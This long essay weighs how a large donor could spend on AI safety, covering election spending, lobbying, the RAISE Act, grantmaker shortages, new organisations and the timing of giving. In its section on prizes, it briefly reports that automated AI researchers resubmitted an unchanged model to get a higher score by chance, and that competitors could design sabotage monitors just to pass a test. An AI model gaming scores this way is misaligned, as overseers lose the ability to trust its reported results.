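State races are cheaper, so the same money may have more effect there. In one Californian Assembly primary, the labour leader Ada Briceño's own polling in April showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival. Interest groups, led by Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire, then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. He advanced to the general election and won the seat. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that almost all the Democrats the new technology groups favoured won. The two largest groups say they don't campaign on any particular issue, so these victories may not be votes against AI regulation.

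Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support on policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. It can work without changing an election result, for example if a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

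### What research says about political money

Election experiments support the networks' preference for primaries. Kalla and Broockman's 49 field experiments found effects in some primaries but none on average in general elections. They mostly tested contact such as visits, calls and mail. Early contact sometimes persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect had faded by election day. The money for Graham arrived in the last weeks of a general election, when it was least likely to persuade anyone.

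Contributions to legislators also seem to buy less than people assume. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies give so little when politicians control trillions of dollars. Defence companies' donations, for example, were a tiny fraction of the value of their government contracts. If donations reliably bought contracts, the companies should have given far more.

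Ansolabehere and his colleagues reviewed roughly 40 studies of whether campaign contributions changed legislators' votes. In about three quarters of the cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or ran opposite to the expected direction. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics. Their evidence predates super PACs. It also concerns recorded votes, so it could miss favours done in committee or clauses removed before the vote.

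Lobbying may be worth paying for even if its effect is small. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang modelled how companies for and against federal energy policies chose how much to spend lobbying on each one in 2007 and 2008, and estimated how that spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return was more than 130%. For instance, if $1 million of lobbying adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a policy worth $2.3 billion to a company, the expected gain is $2.3 million.

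The figure depends on Kang's model. Energy companies also know fairly well what a tax credit is worth to them, while an AI safety donor has no comparable estimate of what a law is worth.

### When a tiny chance is worth buying

Suppose, as an invented example, that $20 million of lobbying would raise the chance of a federal testing law from 10% to 10.5%, and that the law would cut existential risk by 20 basis points. The expected reduction is

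0.005 × 20 = 0.1 basis points

The donor is therefore paying $200 million per basis point, towards the low end of Linchuan Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion. If the best research grants cost $500 million per basis point, lobbying would be better if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Change to the example | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| None | $200M |
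| The law has a 50% chance of surviving in a useful form | $400M |
| The law would cut risk by only 2 basis points | $2B |
| Lobbying adds 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5 | $2B |

A donor could not learn from experience which row is right. Researchers would need nearly 60,000 similar bills with lobbying, and as many without, to reliably distinguish a 10% chance of passing from a 10.5% chance. So the estimate has to rest on detailed knowledge of a bill, such as which committee members are undecided and what would persuade them.

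Success stories are weak evidence that lobbying works. The Counterfactual cites Nvidia, which spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, and the government then weakened its controls on chip exports. But the Trump administration was also negotiating over trade with China, so it had other reasons to relax the controls.

### What New York's RAISE Act lost

A bill can change substantially after a legislature passes it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for amendments that brought it closer to a weaker Californian law.

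| | Passed in June 2025 | After negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10M, then $30M for later violations | $1M, then $3M |
| Safety plans | Developers must publish them | Developers must publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

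"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The ban was the provision that most directly addressed catastrophic risk, though a court might have struggled to decide which risks were unreasonable. A $3 million fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The remaining provisions mainly require companies to make disclosures and assign officials to read them. New York did keep a faster reporting deadline than California, which allows 15 days for most incidents.

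Election spending began late in the dispute over the bill. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, and released its first advertisement against him in December. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The millions spent later were for his congressional race and could not have changed the law.

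The cost of lobbying on the bill itself is harder to establish, because New York's reports usually give a client's total across several bills. It is also impossible to separate the companies' influence from Hochul's own wish to match California and the threat of federal action against state laws. Still, the timing suggests that donors who support a state bill should keep some money for the months after the legislature passes it, when opponents in New York needed to persuade only the governor.

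### The dispute over federal preemption

Money spent on a state law like the RAISE Act could be wasted if a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

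OpenAI and Leading the Future favour a single federal system. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and Congress is better placed than state legislatures to deal with national security. The worry is that Congress will abolish the state rules and put little in their place. According to Anthropic, Public First Action opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. That leaves room for a bargain in which safety advocates accept a single federal system in exchange for strict rules.

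Blocking a law in Congress is usually easier than passing one, since a bill needs both chambers, the president's signature and generally 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cites the 60-vote rule as a reason why regulation needs a broad coalition. But a federal law preempting state laws normally needs 60 votes too, so safety advocates defending state laws have the same advantage that the industry has when it opposes federal ones, except when preemption is part of a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority. On this view, spending $1 million to defend existing state laws may do more good than spending it on a new federal law.

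State laws can be useful even if Congress later preempts them, because a company that must already publish its safety plans in New York has less reason to resist a national requirement to do so. A donor should still discount the benefits of a state law for the chance that Congress overrides it with something weaker.

### Will richer opponents just spend more?

Political spending provokes more political spending. Kovacevich believes Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. Public First was founded in response to Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Public First raised $20 million in ten days in June, which its organisers attributed to anger at attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

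Suppose each side's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total spending. Safety advocates start with $20 million against their opponents' $50 million, and a donor gives them another $20 million.

| Opponents' response | Spending | Advocates' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | $20M against $50M | 29% |
| No response | $40M against $50M | 44% |
| They add $20M too | $40M against $70M | 36% |
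| They double their spending | $40M against $100M | 29% |

In this invented example, the poorer side still gains if opponents match the gift dollar for dollar, because the same sum is a larger increase for the side that started with less. The gift achieves nothing if opponents increase their spending by the same proportion, and does harm if they increase it by more. Opponents could afford such increases. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the 2026 elections across all causes, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

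But in 2026 some of the richest opponents reduced their spending as the campaign went on. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. Meta took back its $25 million without explaining why. Brockman's cancelled gift and Meta's refunds together come to almost twice what Public First's super PACs spent on election advertising. Backlash from employees and voters can harm an AI company that spends on politics, and that limits escalation more than the amount of money the company has.

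## Should new money expand existing work or open new channels?

A 2026 essay in The Counterfactual on how to spend billions on AI safety argues that media and politics can absorb billions immediately, but research cannot, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Studios, advertising agencies and campaign firms already exist and often handle huge budgets. A blockbuster such as *Barbie* costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion in 2012. The two AI networks also spent quickly, putting at least $117 million into the 2026 midterms in about 15 months.

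Absorptive capacity is the amount a whole field can spend well in a given period. The budgets of films and campaigns show only how much those industries can spend, not how much they can spend well. Public First's super PACs put 57% of their advertising money into one primary, which their candidate lost. In a discussion of *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), commenter Nick Laing argued that new lobbying organisations usually can't use millions cost-effectively in their first couple of years.

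Without dismissing research, The Counterfactual recommends that funders recruit grantmakers, senior researchers and operations staff now so that the field can use more money later.

### Has research absorbed the new money?

Coefficient Giving's recent growth is the best available evidence on this question. Its AI safety commitments should roughly triple this year, largely because it is making bigger grants. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million it has ever made date from this year, and its largest named AI grants went to research groups such as Resolution and Redwood. It still turns down many proposals, including good ones, so it has not run out of things to fund.

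However, many of these commitments cover several years, so they may pay for only about $400 million of work a year. The field's small workforce also limits how much money it can use. The $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026 comes to $740,000 for each of the field's roughly 2,500 full-time workers, even though AI companies and governments pay many of their salaries. Much of the money must therefore be for later years, computing or higher pay.

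The Counterfactual is therefore wrong that research has no room for more money, but probably right that the field could not use several billion dollars more each year with its present staff. Spending on computing may raise that limit, since Resolution would like more than $1 billion if its automated research goes well. The field could plausibly absorb $1 billion from a donor over five years, or $200 million a year. The objection is serious for a donor who spends $10 billion over the same period, because that adds $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

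### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, the people who find, investigate and recommend grants. Three investigators on Coefficient's technical safety team placed $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each.

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often hires nobody and the money goes ungranted for another year. At those rates, a donor giving $200 million a year would need two to seven grantmakers, and one giving $2 billion would need 20 to 67, possibly more than the whole field has.

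Muehlhauser described three ways of making grants. A grantmaker can assess incoming proposals, often reshaping them; renew the grants of groups that have done well and encourage them to expand; or identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organisation start. Creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two. Coefficient has nevertheless moved towards it, because nobody was sending good applications for some of the work it considered most important, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies. It closed a request for proposals to free staff for creating organisations.

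It is unclear how experienced these grantmakers must be. Muehlhauser's colleague Julian Hazell suggested about six years of work, but Muehlhauser replied that he had hired several generalists straight from university who soon moved large sums. A commenter pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient can take on only so many junior people before it needs more managers, as research groups do.

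Simpler procedures help funders approve grants faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after their first conversation. Faster approval leaves less time to find problems. Hazell thinks his team tripled its staff and its grants without lowering the impact per dollar, which is encouraging, but he is judging his own team's work.

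Paying for more grantmakers looks like good value. If work loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumed, leaving $30 million unspent for a year costs the equivalent of $6 million, many times a grantmaker's salary. The Counterfactual suggests adding a grantmaking stream to the Astra Fellowship and a grantmaking course at BlueDot. Graduates of a course could handle smaller grants, though it won't quickly prepare them to judge a $50 million one.

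### Founders, managers and time

Even when a grant is approved quickly, the recipient still has to hire and train people. Suppose a research group has four managers, each of whom can train two new people every six months. It can add 16 people in a year, whether its grant is $20 million or $50 million. It could grow faster by hiring managers from outside, but they would also need time to learn the work.

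Marcus Abramovitch, who measured the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTubers, also told Bentham's Bulldog that it is very hard to build a new organisation capable of handling large sums before any money arrives. New organisations cannot pay staff with money that Anthropic's founders have only pledged, and he doubted that all of it would materialise. A donor with cash can therefore fund this early building now, while the much larger pledged sums are unavailable.

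### Could good organisations take $10 million each?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found Muehlhauser's account puzzling. As a quick illustration, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade (which studies dangerous AI behaviour), Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). If such gaps exist, it is unclear why a lack of grantmakers would leave money unspent.

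Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap, each with a different implication for a new donor.

| Coefficient's reason | Implication for another donor |
|---|---|
| The group wants several funders, and money from others is scarcer | The new donor's money is especially useful |
| More spending would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar | Fund it only with a lower bar or a different view of its value |
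| The group found new uses for money soon after its last grant | A quick check of the new plans may be enough |
| Coefficient has not had time to consider a renewal or expansion | A grant speeds up the work, but may replace Coefficient's later money |

Three of the four reasons leave room for other donors. A donor spending $200 million a year could give away a quarter of it in five $10 million grants, with little investigation. These funding gaps can close quickly, though. METR had won large commitments by August, and another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all the groups on Alexander's list.

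Outsiders often cannot see which gaps remain. Muehlhauser said that a group may have just won a huge grant that nobody has heard about. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a proposal for a public database of AI safety funding opportunities, describes the same problem with small projects, where outsiders cannot tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. Sharing this information would take little effort and would help any new donor even more than it would help the Fund.

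Alexander also asked how the Survival and Flourishing Fund could do good by having temporary staff investigate for a month or two and fund groups that seemed good and short of money. He reasoned that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser guessed that many of the fund's grants fell under his four reasons, though in some cases he had private information that made him more pessimistic. He added that most of his new staff's time would go into strategy and recruiting founders, which is much slower. His answer persuasively explains why Coefficient wants more staff, and it also means that a new donor could start with known groups while building a team to create others.

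### Five ways to spend more

The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all five on the same scale.

| Option | Speed | Staff time per dollar | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger renewals | Weeks or months | Low | A good team grows too fast |
| New organisations | One to three years to reach a large size | High | The founders are weak or repeat existing work |
| Prizes and payment for results | Slow unless a good test exists | High at first, then low | Competitors meet the target without solving the problem |
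| Investment in companies | Months | Medium | Profit pulls the company away from safety |
| Buying from existing industries | Weeks | Low if the donor knows what to order | Money goes quickly into work that achieves little |

Renewals are the easiest grants to judge because the donor can look at what a group has already done. But they favour the ideas the field already has. If every existing group has missed an important problem, giving them more money may not help.

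Coefficient's main attempt to create new groups is Project Tailwind, a call for founders who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has three stages:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9–18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation and expand it over 18–36 months
- $20 million to more than $200 million for an outstanding founding team or a group with a strong record

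Founders can apply for the next stage after three months if their work is going well. This limits how much Coefficient spends on untested teams. Suppose a donor gives 20 teams $1 million each, then $10 million to each of the best five and $100 million to the best of those. The donor spends $170 million in total, but only the first $20 million goes to untested teams.

Finding teams is harder than funding them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page describes founders as essential to building the institutions AI safety lacks, and lists talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, also from Coefficient Giving, says the funder expects many of its best leads to come from this outreach rather than from the public form.

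The FTX Future Fund's experience supports that expectation. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund received more than 1,700 applications to an open call and funded 69. The fund had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the promising applicants already worked in it. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to devise a project, so the call may have been a poor test of how many founders exist.

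Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture capital firm. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists cyber defence and AI model security among the areas where Halcyon looks for projects. McCormick, its founder, says on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* page that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years, and that they went on to raise over $300 million. That averages roughly $15 million each, but a few probably raised most of it, and some might have started without Halcyon. Catalyze Impact ran a smaller pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young organisations, several of which have received initial funding.

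Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* argues there is far more room for this approach. It cites Sutter Hill, an investment firm that develops ideas for companies and recruits people to run them. The firm deployed $3.1 billion in 2021. The comparison is too generous to philanthropy. A start-up's sales help investors decide whether to put in more money, whereas an AI safety group can work for years without anyone knowing whether it has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

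Donors may therefore need unusual patience. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, cites Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation as a model. He spent about 80% of his division's budget on molecular biology for roughly two decades, starting before the field had a name. By 1965, 15 of the field's 18 Nobel laureates had received Rockefeller money. But many similar bets must have failed without anyone writing about them, and a donor who expects advanced AI soon can't wait 20 years for results.

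### Paying for results

The Counterfactual proposes billion-dollar prizes for solving key technical problems. With a prize, the donor doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, but somebody has to define what counts as a solution.

Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, took this problem seriously in her winning entry to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's contest, which asked, among other things, what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its money. She proposed spending $40–60 billion over ten years to end the airborne spread of disease, partly because AI could help people engineer a pandemic. Her plan includes $15 billion in advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product if it meets a set standard, for lamps whose light kills germs but is safe for people. Before most of the buying, she would spend $5 billion on research into what the lamps must do and on trials of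 whether they work.

Donors can specify few AI safety products precisely enough to offer a prize for them. A donor could promise $100 million for a monitor that catches 99% of sabotage attempts in a test, but competitors would then design their monitors to pass that test. Anthropic's automated researchers sometimes resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, and people competing for a large prize would have more to gain than those agents did. The donor should set aside part of the prize for anyone who can defeat the winning monitor. Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for whether a superintelligence is aligned, so a prize for aligning one would be premature.

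Payment for results also comes after the work, so a small team may need a grant or an investor to compete. That brings back the problem of choosing between teams.

### Companies and contractors

Investing in a company can stretch a budget further than a grant, because some of the money may come back. If a $10 million investment returns $6 million on average, its net cost is $4 million. Pathways AI argues that companies also find it easier to raise capital and attract staff, and cites OpenAI and Apollo Research, which both converted from nonprofits. OpenAI is an awkward example for a safety donor, because it grew by becoming a leading developer of the technology the donor worries about.

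Tailwind will consider only companies whose legal form commits them to a public benefit, and it warns that funding them is more complex and takes longer. Investment suits products that customers want, such as software that protects AI models from theft. It suits outside evaluators less well, since they should not depend on AI companies for revenue.

Pathways AI also suggests a fund to insure insurers against disasters such as attacks by rogue agents. The fund could use a billion dollars of capital with few grantmakers, and might persuade insurers to cover hospitals and local governments. But one incident could affect thousands of customers at once and exhaust the fund. Much of its value would also depend on whether the insurers required better security, because otherwise it would mainly pay for damage rather than prevent it. Pathways AI presents these as novel ideas to explore rather than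 considered recommendations.

Donors can also buy services from law firms, advertising agencies, computing providers and universities. In Asterisk's discussion of AI money, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that universities could absorb $100 million or $1 billion relatively quickly. They already have buildings, payrolls and staff. But a general gift may do little for AI safety unless the university's researchers want to work on it.

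Reich also said that wealthy donors in Silicon Valley tend to want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing many people. He thinks they can usually have only two of the three. Hiring contractors doesn't solve this, because somebody must still decide what to order and check the result. Reich's solution is to give through an organisation that already employs experts, such as Coefficient, which has about 180 staff.

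### Two funding surges and their aftermath

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the number of publications from American laboratories kept rising, but not much faster than before. They accept that nobody can be sure slower budget growth would have produced more.

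The greater harm came when growth stopped. By 2007 the NIH budget bought 10.9% less research than at its peak. Universities had hired staff and financed record amounts of construction because they expected more money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) reports that applications for the main grant to individual scientists rose from about 24,240 in 1998 to 29,573 in 2003. The average annual budget of these grants grew from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009. *Re-aim Blame for NIH's Hard Times* (Bishop and Varmus, 2006) reports that the success rate fell from over 30% in 2003 to under 20%. Young researchers who had trained during the boom suffered most, because they were looking for their own laboratories just as money became scarcer.

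Freeman and Van Reenen explain that the cost of expansion rises faster than its speed. Suppose recruitment and disruption cost a group $2,000 times the square of the number of people it hires in a year. Hiring 40 people in one year costs $3.2 million, while hiring 20 a year for two years costs $1.6 million. The faster plan gains 20 researcher-years, at an added cost of $80,000 each before salaries. That may be worth paying if AI will soon automate most research, a deadline that medical research did not have.

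AI safety funding is growing much faster than the NIH's did, more than tripling in a year. Some of the people it attracts could return to well-paid jobs in industry if the money stopped, but a new nonprofit with a long lease and one funder could not adjust so easily.

The Future Fund grew even faster and ended abruptly. It launched in February 2022 with a plan to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes, including $20 million for AI. The core team had about five people, so each moved roughly $26 million in four months, an annual rate of almost $80 million. They had help from outside advisers and from more than 100 people they had given their own budgets. The 41 awards of at least $500,000 accounted for $109 million of the total.

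The fund collapsed when the exchange behind it failed, not because of its speed. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes recipients who had lost their funding or feared having to repay it. They needed other funders, or reserves from a donor whose money was safe. Investigating each project carefully would not have protected them.

### When to expand a group and when to start one

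An organisation that asks for a large increase should be able to explain what it would do with the last million dollars as well as the first. Suppose a group that spends $10 million a year asks for $30 million. It can describe $5 million worth of projects that it had to turn down and has people to lead, but the other $15 million of the increase is for unspecified growth. The donor should provide the extra $5 million and offer more when those projects have leaders, staff and early results. Coefficient did something similar when it made $52 million of Resolution's grant conditional.

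New work usually belongs in an existing group if it needs expertise, relationships or access that the group already has. Coefficient advises founders to talk to people already working on a problem, and is open to funding a new team within an existing organisation rather than a new organisation. A new organisation may also need its own director, accountant and lawyers. If these cost $1.5 million a year, they add 50% to the cost of a $3 million project but only 3% to that of a $50 million one.

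A separate organisation is worth the extra cost when the work requires independence. An evaluator that needs AI companies' cooperation should not also run advertisements against them, and a charity cannot run an election campaign. A new group also makes sense when nobody is doing an important task and existing groups have turned down money to do it. If there is no suitable founder, the donor should pay for a search for one or a small trial before setting aside $50 million for the organisation.

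Whichever option the donor chooses, they should plan for when funding stops growing. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding money to research grants for institutions to save, so that they could support their researchers through such a period. An organisation that spends $10 million a year and saves an extra $1 million a year from the donor would have $5 million after five years, enough to keep its staff for six months while it looked for another funder.

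## Should the money be spent now or held?

A donor who keeps a dollar for a year earns a return on it and may learn to use it better, but the time to act may pass. Suppose the return is 10% and there is a 20% chance that the window closes during the year, perhaps because AI companies build systems that nobody can correct. If grants would do equal good this year and next, a held dollar is worth

1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88

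of a dollar spent now, so the donor should spend. If the chance of closing were only 5%, the held dollar would be worth 1.045 and the donor should wait. The two choices are equal when the chance is about 9%.

Holding the money can be better if the donor learns enough in the meantime. A donor who expects to choose grants that are 14% better next year gets 1.10 × 1.14 × 0.80, or just over 1. But that is a large improvement to expect in a year, and a donor who gives nothing will learn less, because much of what donors learn comes from watching their earlier grants.

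Grants may also do different amounts of good in the two years. A donor who rushes to spend $1 billion in one year will fund weak projects. If the last $10 million would do only 0.7 times as much good as the same sum next year, the donor should hold it, because 0.7 is less than 0.88. The donor should keep spending this year until the marginal value falls to 0.88 of next year's, which is the rule of equal marginal values applied to time.

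### A model of the whole field's spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, extended this comparison over many decades. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Their model works as follows:

1. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety. It spends some each year on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows.
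2. Research accumulates, and loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research.
3. Influence has sharper diminishing returns, since doubling the spending produces only 15% more. Half of it disappears in 2.8 years, and competition makes it more expensive over time.
4. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
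5. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. It weights the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives then, and picks the spending plan with the best overall odds.

Because research has diminishing returns, spending $100 million on it in each of two years produces 62% more than spending $200 million in one. This is a reason to spread spending out, but the chance that advanced AI arrives early is a reason to spend sooner. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

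| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The dates are medians, meaning the funder thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before them as after. The community was then spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that it should spend faster. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. But timing matters least in that case, where the best plan beat spending a steady 4% a year by less than 2%, compared with 39% for a medium problem and a 2030 median.

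These percentages are less reliable than they look. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs, but "sometimes no more". More than half of the effective altruist wealth on which the starting sum was based belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, which collapsed weeks after the model appeared. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. In a rival model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is also higher when timelines are short, but never more than 5% a year.

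Some versions of the model give odd results. In one, the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then draws on them in a final push that peaks after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that it might discredit the model. Cook also accepted the economist Philip Trammell's criticism of how the model handles emergency spending once AGI is clearly close. The case for spending more than 3% holds up better against these problems than the case for spending 35%.

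### The same logic in late 2026

In the model's 2030 scenario, AGI was eight years away. A donor today who expects AGI around 2034 has the same timeline, which suggests spending 25–35% a year. A donor who expects it around 2050 falls between the model's two slower scenarios, which suggests spending roughly 5–18% a year.

Many people now expect transformative AI sooner than 2034. Coefficient Giving says many experts think it could arrive within a few years, and one of its teams plans only for that possibility. Its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. A median of 2030 is closer than any Cook and Corlouer tested, and their logic implies spending even faster, up to the limit of what organisations can absorb.

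With $1 billion and a 10% annual return, a donor who spends 35% a year pays out $350 million in the first year and has about a quarter of the original sum left after four years. A donor who spends 5% a year pays out $50 million in the first year and has 19% more than the original sum after four years. If AGI arrives in 2030, the second donor will have left most of the money unused.

The model treats all donors as one, so its spending rate is for the whole field. If other donors are spending too slowly, a single donor should spend faster than that rate to make up for it.

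### The case for patience

Phil Trammell is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money to give away much later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* illustrates the idea with $1,000 that grows at 5% a year to about $131,500 after a century.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, adds a strategic reason to wait. When funders support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future, in the simplest settings the patient ones spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. For example, if an impatient foundation plans to give a field $10 million a year for five years, until its money runs out, it may give less if a patient donor also gives now. If the patient donor waits five years instead, they can give from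 a larger fund when the field is short of money.

Both arguments weaken if AGI may come soon. With a 10% return and a 20% yearly chance that it becomes too late to spend the money usefully, a dollar held for ten years is worth 28 cents spent now. At a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance, holding is still better, so it remains reasonable for a donor who is confident that AGI is far off. Even then, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

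The strategic argument for waiting may reverse in AI safety. Many of the richest new donors are Anthropic founders and staff, who aren't yet free to sell most of their shares. A donor with cash who expects others to give late should give early, for the same reason that Trammell's patient donor waits when others give early.

### Waiting until AI can do the work

The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a newer reason to hold the money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about unfinished research, he and Tom Davidson discuss an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. They suggest that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times on the way to it. Donors could then pay for huge numbers of AI systems to work as researchers, which would remove the shortage of people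 that limits organisations today. On this view, donors should spend most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than treat AGI as a deadline.

If the returns are that large, the argument for holding is strong, because a tenfold return would justify it even if there were nearly a 90% chance that the money became useless.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill's draft has a large donor giving perhaps 5% of the current budget by the end of 2029. Manifund prefers 30–50%. Over three years, MacAskill's figure works out to about 2% of the original sum a year, and Manifund's to 10–17%. Manifund stands to gain from early giving, and half-seriously suggests that somebody give $100 million to its own programme, which lets chosen individuals make grants.

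Its best argument is that other donors' AI stock will grow in value too. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, everyone else will be giving $1 trillion a year and the donor will provide 1% of the funding.

The example is exaggerated, because the $1 trillion covers every cause. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the donor's $10 billion would be a sixth of the field's total. Under logarithmic returns, spending the $10 billion then would do only about a quarter as much good as doubling the field's funding now. A tenfold return is therefore not enough to justify waiting if other donors get the same return.

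Manifund also objects that a donor who hands AI systems billions to solve alignment may be giving up the control that the money was meant to protect. MacAskill himself worries that giving well at scale may depend on lessons that take years to learn in the real world, however much AI labour a donor can buy. A donor who hopes to spend $10 billion in 2030 should therefore build a team and make grants well before then.

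The disagreement matters less for $1 billion than for $50 billion. According to Manifund, MacAskill thinks current opportunities justify spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Unless other donors fund them, those opportunities could use up $1 billion within a few years.

### When will the other money arrive?

Suppose the donor has $1 billion to divide between this year and next, with the same 10% return and 20% chance that the window closes. Other donors give $1.85 billion this year, and the benefit of each year's spending grows logarithmically. The best division depends heavily on how much the other donors give next year.

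| Other donors' giving next year | Spend now | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $200M | $800M |
| Stays the same | $670M | $330M |
| Rises by 36% or more | $1B | $0 |

A forecast of other people's giving can therefore matter as much as a forecast of AI progress. Canelakes reports that most holders of Anthropic shares cannot sell for up to 180 days after the flotation, until mid-May 2027. This lock-up could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, or until after third-quarter results if those come first. The founders may be able to sell some shares around the 180-day mark.

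When a lock-up ends, people can give but don't have to, and donor-advised funds can hold the money indefinitely. If the funds' holders pay out 20% a year, just under half the money will have reached charities after three years. At 5% a year, only 14% will have. A safety group that expects this money should not rely on it for its 2027 budget, and perhaps not for 2028.

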